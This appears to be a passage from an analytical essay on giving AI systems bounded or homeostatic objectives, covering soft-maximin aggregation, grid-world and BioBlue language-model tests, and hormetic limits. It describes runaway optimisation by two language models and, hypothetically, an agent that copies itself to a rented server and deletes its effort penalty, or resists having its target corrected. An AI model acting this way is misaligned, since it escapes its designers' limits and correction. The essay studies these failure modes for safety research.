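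This proposal deals well with manipulation, because most people already agree that a good adviser does not deceive a client to get a better review. It is less effective against long-standing injustice, because standards, like preferences, can adapt to hardship. If everyone in the village thinks girls should leave school at ten, they may also think a good adviser would never mention the course. Negotiation would help only if it included people from outside the village, or if the women had a real chance to learn about the alternatives first.

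## Giving AI systems bounded or homeostatic objectives

Engineers who cannot decide which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve can still limit how far the system goes in serving any of them. Some writers propose giving AI systems goals modeled on biological needs such as thirst. An animal stops drinking when it has drunk enough, and an AI system with a similar goal would have a reason to stop when it had done enough.

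The claim that AI systems should have bounded objectives is about good design, and it does not follow from the claim that human preferences are bounded. A saver who wants only enough for a modest retirement may still do best with a fund manager who tries to earn as much as possible. Nor does the usefulness of a bounded system show that its user's preferences are bounded. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees can suit an owner whose desire for money has no limit. A system that perfectly copied someone's bounded utility function would also have a bounded one, but the ceiling could be so high that it never affected the system's behavior.

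### Targets and diminishing returns

An objective for some quantity x can have a limit in several senses:

- −(x − 100)² is highest when x is 100 and falls on both sides. This is a homeostatic objective.
- ln(1 + x) always rises with x, but more and more slowly. It has diminishing returns and no ceiling.
- 1 − e^(−x) also always rises, but it never reaches 1.

Only the homeostatic objective treats more of x as worse once there is enough. It has a maximum but no minimum, so it is not fully bounded. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, a one-in-a-million chance of being 100,000 units off counts as much as being 100 units off for certain, and an agent might go to great lengths to avoid such an unlikely disaster.

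Pihlakas (2024; early versions co-written with Joel Pyykkö), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues for giving AI systems several homeostatic objectives at once. Overeating harms the health that eating is supposed to protect, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. An agent that must keep both food and water near their targets therefore cannot succeed by pushing one to an extreme. In the simulated world of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), for example, an agent that stays at a spot rich in one resource meets that need while its other needs grow. Squaring the deviations from the targets further encourages balance, because being 10 units off on one need gives a penalty of 100, while being 5 units off on each of two needs gives a total penalty of only 50.

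Once every quantity is in range, the agent has nothing more to gain and can stop acting. Pihlakas expects this to reduce side effects and weaken the incentive for extreme actions. For means to other ends, such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead of a target. Unlike extra food eaten today, extra money saved today can meet next year's needs.

An AI system could also regulate a quantity in someone else, such as a patient's blood sugar. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent whose energy falls too low cannot move until its partner feeds it. Agents can learn to infer a partner's energy from its emotional display.

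Part of the case for homeostatic objectives is that they accurately represent goals for which more is not always better. A system that manages blood sugar must account for this, but an ordinary maximiser could do so too if its utility function peaked in the healthy range. Whether targets make a system safer is a separate question that depends on what the system can do to keep its quantities in range.

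### Adding up several goals

Suppose a robot has ten hours a week to divide between cleaning and repairs. An hour of cleaning produces 3 units of benefit and an hour of repairs produces 2. If the robot maximises the plain sum of benefits, it spends all ten hours cleaning and does no repairs, scoring 30 compared with 25 for an even split.

Now suppose the robot maximises ln(1 + cleaning) + ln(1 + repairs). Ten hours of cleaning scores ln 31 + ln 1 = 3.4, while an even split scores ln 16 + ln 11 = 5.2. The best division is about 5.1 hours of cleaning and 4.9 of repairs. The choice of units also matters less. If engineers recorded repairs on a scale ten times finer, an hour of repairs would count as 20 units, and a robot maximising the plain sum would switch to spending the whole week on repairs. A robot maximising the sum of logarithms would only cut its cleaning from 5.1 hours to 4.9.

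The logarithm works because it is *concave*, meaning each extra unit adds less than the one before. A plain sum is correct instead when one quantity can replace another. If the robot earned money from two customers, for example, a pound from one would replace a pound from the other.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested four concave functions, which they apply to each objective's score before adding the results:

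- SFELLA is ln(x + 1) for positive scores and 1 − e^(−x) for the rest.
- ELA is 1 − e^(−x) for all scores.
- LELA is 1 − e^(−x) + x.
- SEBA leaves performance scores as they are and replaces a safety score x, which cannot be above zero, with −x².

Suppose a reckless plan scores 5 on performance and −2 on safety, and a careful plan scores 2 and 0:

| Method | Reckless plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
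| Plain sum | 3 | 2 |
| SFELLA | −4.6 | 1.1 |
| ELA | −5.4 | 0.9 |
| LELA | −2.4 | 2.9 |
| SEBA | 1 | 2 |

All four concave methods favour the careful plan, but only ELA puts a ceiling on every objective. An engineer can therefore get this balance without bounding the system's goals.

These methods soften an older rule called *maximin*, which selects the plan whose worst score is highest. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, explains why the strict rule can keep a system from acting. With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them slightly worse, so doing nothing usually scores best. A soft version lets a large gain outweigh a trivial loss.

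The tests used four small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal in six moves if it left some doors open behind it, in eight if it closed them, or in ten by a longer route without doors. Leaving a door open carried a penalty, so the eight-move option was best. SFELLA learned faster than an earlier method on three of the four tasks. The earlier method puts safety first up to a threshold and then maximises performance. After training, both did equally well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show their functions can safely model human preferences. In a separate essay, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert say they are "moderately convinced" that research on systems with several objectives is worthwhile for safety.

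### Tests on learning agents and language models

Pihlakas built nine grid worlds to find out whether learning systems can handle goals of this kind. An agent moved around 25 squares for 400 steps at a time. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) each trained for about a million steps per task, in several configurations. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, had one practice run and one test run on each task. A set of handwritten rules gave a rough idea of what a competent agent could score. These are some of the average scores when the layout of the map kept changing:

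| Task | Random moves | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Harvest food that regrows | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Share food with another agent | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

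Systems that were nearly perfect at collecting food did no better than chance at eating the right amount. When the food could regrow, moving at random beat even the handwritten rules, because a randomly moving agent took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

These scores are weak evidence that maximisers cannot learn when to stop. The training rewards included a penalty for overeating, so an agent that had learned to maximise them would have stopped. The averages also combine hunger with overeating, so they do not show which of the two caused the low scores. When the map stayed the same between training and testing, one version of DQN improved from −90.7 to −72.9 on the food task, which suggests that part of the difficulty was coping with new maps.

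Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four text tasks, each with ten runs of 100 steps. In the simplest task, the model had to keep a number near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could add to the number but not subtract from it. Each unit it added earned 1 point, but whenever the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the distance. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

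With two such numbers to regulate, both models repeatedly let one go far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both sensibly for a few steps and later began adding 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on to the second number, which ended almost 11,000 above its target of 100. On the second-to-last step, the model added 325, which earned 325 points and left it with a penalty of about 110,000.

In another task, the model could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first total. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the other total, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 points. A hint about balance in the instructions improved the results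 but did not prevent all such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser. But the models were losing points heavily, so an agent that was good at maximising the rewards would have avoided it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider a simpler explanation: the models continued the pattern of their own earlier answers, which is what the series 15, 20, 25, 30 looks like. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the earlier steps, since the current numbers were enough to choose well.

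In *BioBlue: Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that training on plain sums may cause the failures. They cite a 2022 Anthropic method that gave helpfulness and harmlessness linear weights, but they did not test whether concave training would help. Both models they studied date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The paper also presents selected runs instead of failure rates. Still, the runs show that a system can fail to act on a limited goal even when it is told the goal and shown the correct rewards.

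### Limits on repeated actions

Another proposal, *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025), limits how often a system repeats an action. *Hormesis* is a pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. To find the right dose of a behaviour, the paper uses Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant event causes a brief good feeling and then a weaker but longer bad one. Someone who eats a single sweet soon recovers from the slight dip that follows. If they eat another every few minutes, the dips overlap and add up until the person feels worse than if they had eaten none.

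In the mathematical model, each repetition adds to a pleasant store, which halves about every 35 minutes, and then to an unpleasant one, which halves about every 173 minutes. A store of size x has the effect

E × x² / (C² + x²)

where E is the largest possible effect and C is the size that produces half of it. E is 1 for the pleasant store and 3 for the unpleasant one. The net effect is the first minus the second. As the action becomes more frequent, the net effect rises to a peak, called the hormetic apex, and then falls to zero at the hormetic limit.

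Henry and colleagues apply this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI system whose job is to make paperclips turns everything in the universe into them. They imagine an office of ten people who need 0.015 paperclips a minute, or roughly one an hour. They adjust C for the unpleasant store until the curve peaks at that rate, which puts the limit at 0.025 a minute. For an office that occasionally needs a batch of five, they adjust C again and get a peak at five paperclips and a limit of 12.

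They therefore specified the right number of paperclips in the model themselves. A manager could get much the same result with a rule to make one an hour and never more than one and a half. The curve adds to this rule a gradual penalty between the peak and the limit, and a way for the penalty to fade over time.

That penalty also levels off. As production speeds up, the net effect approaches 1 − 3 = −2, so making a million paperclips a minute scores almost the same as making one a minute. An agent guided only by the curve would still stay near the peak. But if its designers added the curve to an unlimited reward for sales, that reward could easily outweigh the penalty.

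Hedonic adaptation contributes very little to the paperclip example. The reasons not to make too many paperclips are storage, cost and damage to the world, none of which depends on anyone getting used to paperclips. The after-effects in the model can even give the wrong answer. At the recommended rate, the agent makes about 7,900 paperclips a year, and its score is the same whether the office uses them or leaves them in a cupboard. Henry and colleagues also suggest that generosity has a limit, but their reason is that a generous agent runs out of things to give.

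The theory fits better where the harm is a person's reaction to repetition. Henry and colleagues earlier designed a tool that limits polarising content on social media according to what a user has recently seen, but they have tested it only in simulations. Even in such cases, an after-effect that lasts for hours is different from adapting to a new job or a disability over several years. Henry and colleagues accept that their assumptions about emotion still need to be validated and that pleasure is an ethically questionable stand-in for human values.

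### Certainty, sub-agents and set points

Capping the reward an agent can get does not limit what it will do to get it. Suppose an agent scores 1 if there are exactly 100 paperclips in a box tonight and 0 otherwise. It has made 100 and is 99 per cent sure of the count. Counting again raises its confidence to 99.9 per cent, and posting a guard raises it to 99.99. Each step adds less to its expected score than the last, but if the objective doesn't penalize extra steps, the agent never has a reason to stop. Giving full score for any count from 95 to 105 does not solve the problem, because the agent can always become surer that the count is in that range.

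Supporters of homeostatic goals reply that an agent with several goals has better uses for its effort. Suppose the second count and the guard would each set back its other goals by 0.001. The agent will count again, because that gains 0.009, but it will not post the guard, because that gains only 0.0009. This works as long as extreme measures set back the agent's other goals by more than they gain. A very capable system might be able to take such measures with little effect on its other goals, or might harm something that none of its goals covers.

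An agent penalized for effort might also delegate the work. It could rent a server, copy its own program there and delete the penalty from the copy. The copy would then guard the paperclips constantly, with almost no effort from the original. Supporters answer that a well-designed agent would count the copy's side effects as its own and give the copy the same limits. That requirement is sensible, but designers have to add it because a target for paperclips does not include it. Pihlakas plans a test in which an agent can create either safe helpers or runaway ones and must learn to create only the safe ones.

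The targets also have to be chosen or learned. Suppose engineers set a care-home assistant to keep each resident at two visits a week. If one resident's family came five times, the assistant would have a reason to discourage them, whereas an assistant that preferred more visits would not. Learning the targets from what people seem satisfied with brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, since a lonely resident may have stopped expecting visitors. Correcting a target later may also be harder than supporters expect when they argue that homeostatic agents will accept changes readily because less is at stake. If the loss is the squared distance from the target, an agent with a target of 100 would count a move to 50 as a loss of 50², or 2,500.

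Preventing deaths fits this approach poorly, because people do not seem to reach a point where they have prevented enough. Smith and colleagues allow for a target of zero harm, which is the right end point. But if the penalty is the square of the number of deaths, going from ten deaths to nine is worth 19 points and going from two to one is worth 3. The agent would give less weight to each death as fewer remained, much like a machine that copied the tired surgeon's fading feelings. A penalty of one point per death also makes zero deaths the best possible outcome, and it counts every death equally, but it lacks the pressure for balance that concave functions provide.

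An ambulance service could avoid some of this difficulty by giving its AI system a narrower objective, such as getting an ambulance to each caller within eight minutes. The system would score no higher for getting one there in seven, even though the service's managers would still want to save more lives. The managers could use what they learned from the calls to decide whether to lower the target, buy more ambulances or spend the money on preventing heart attacks.
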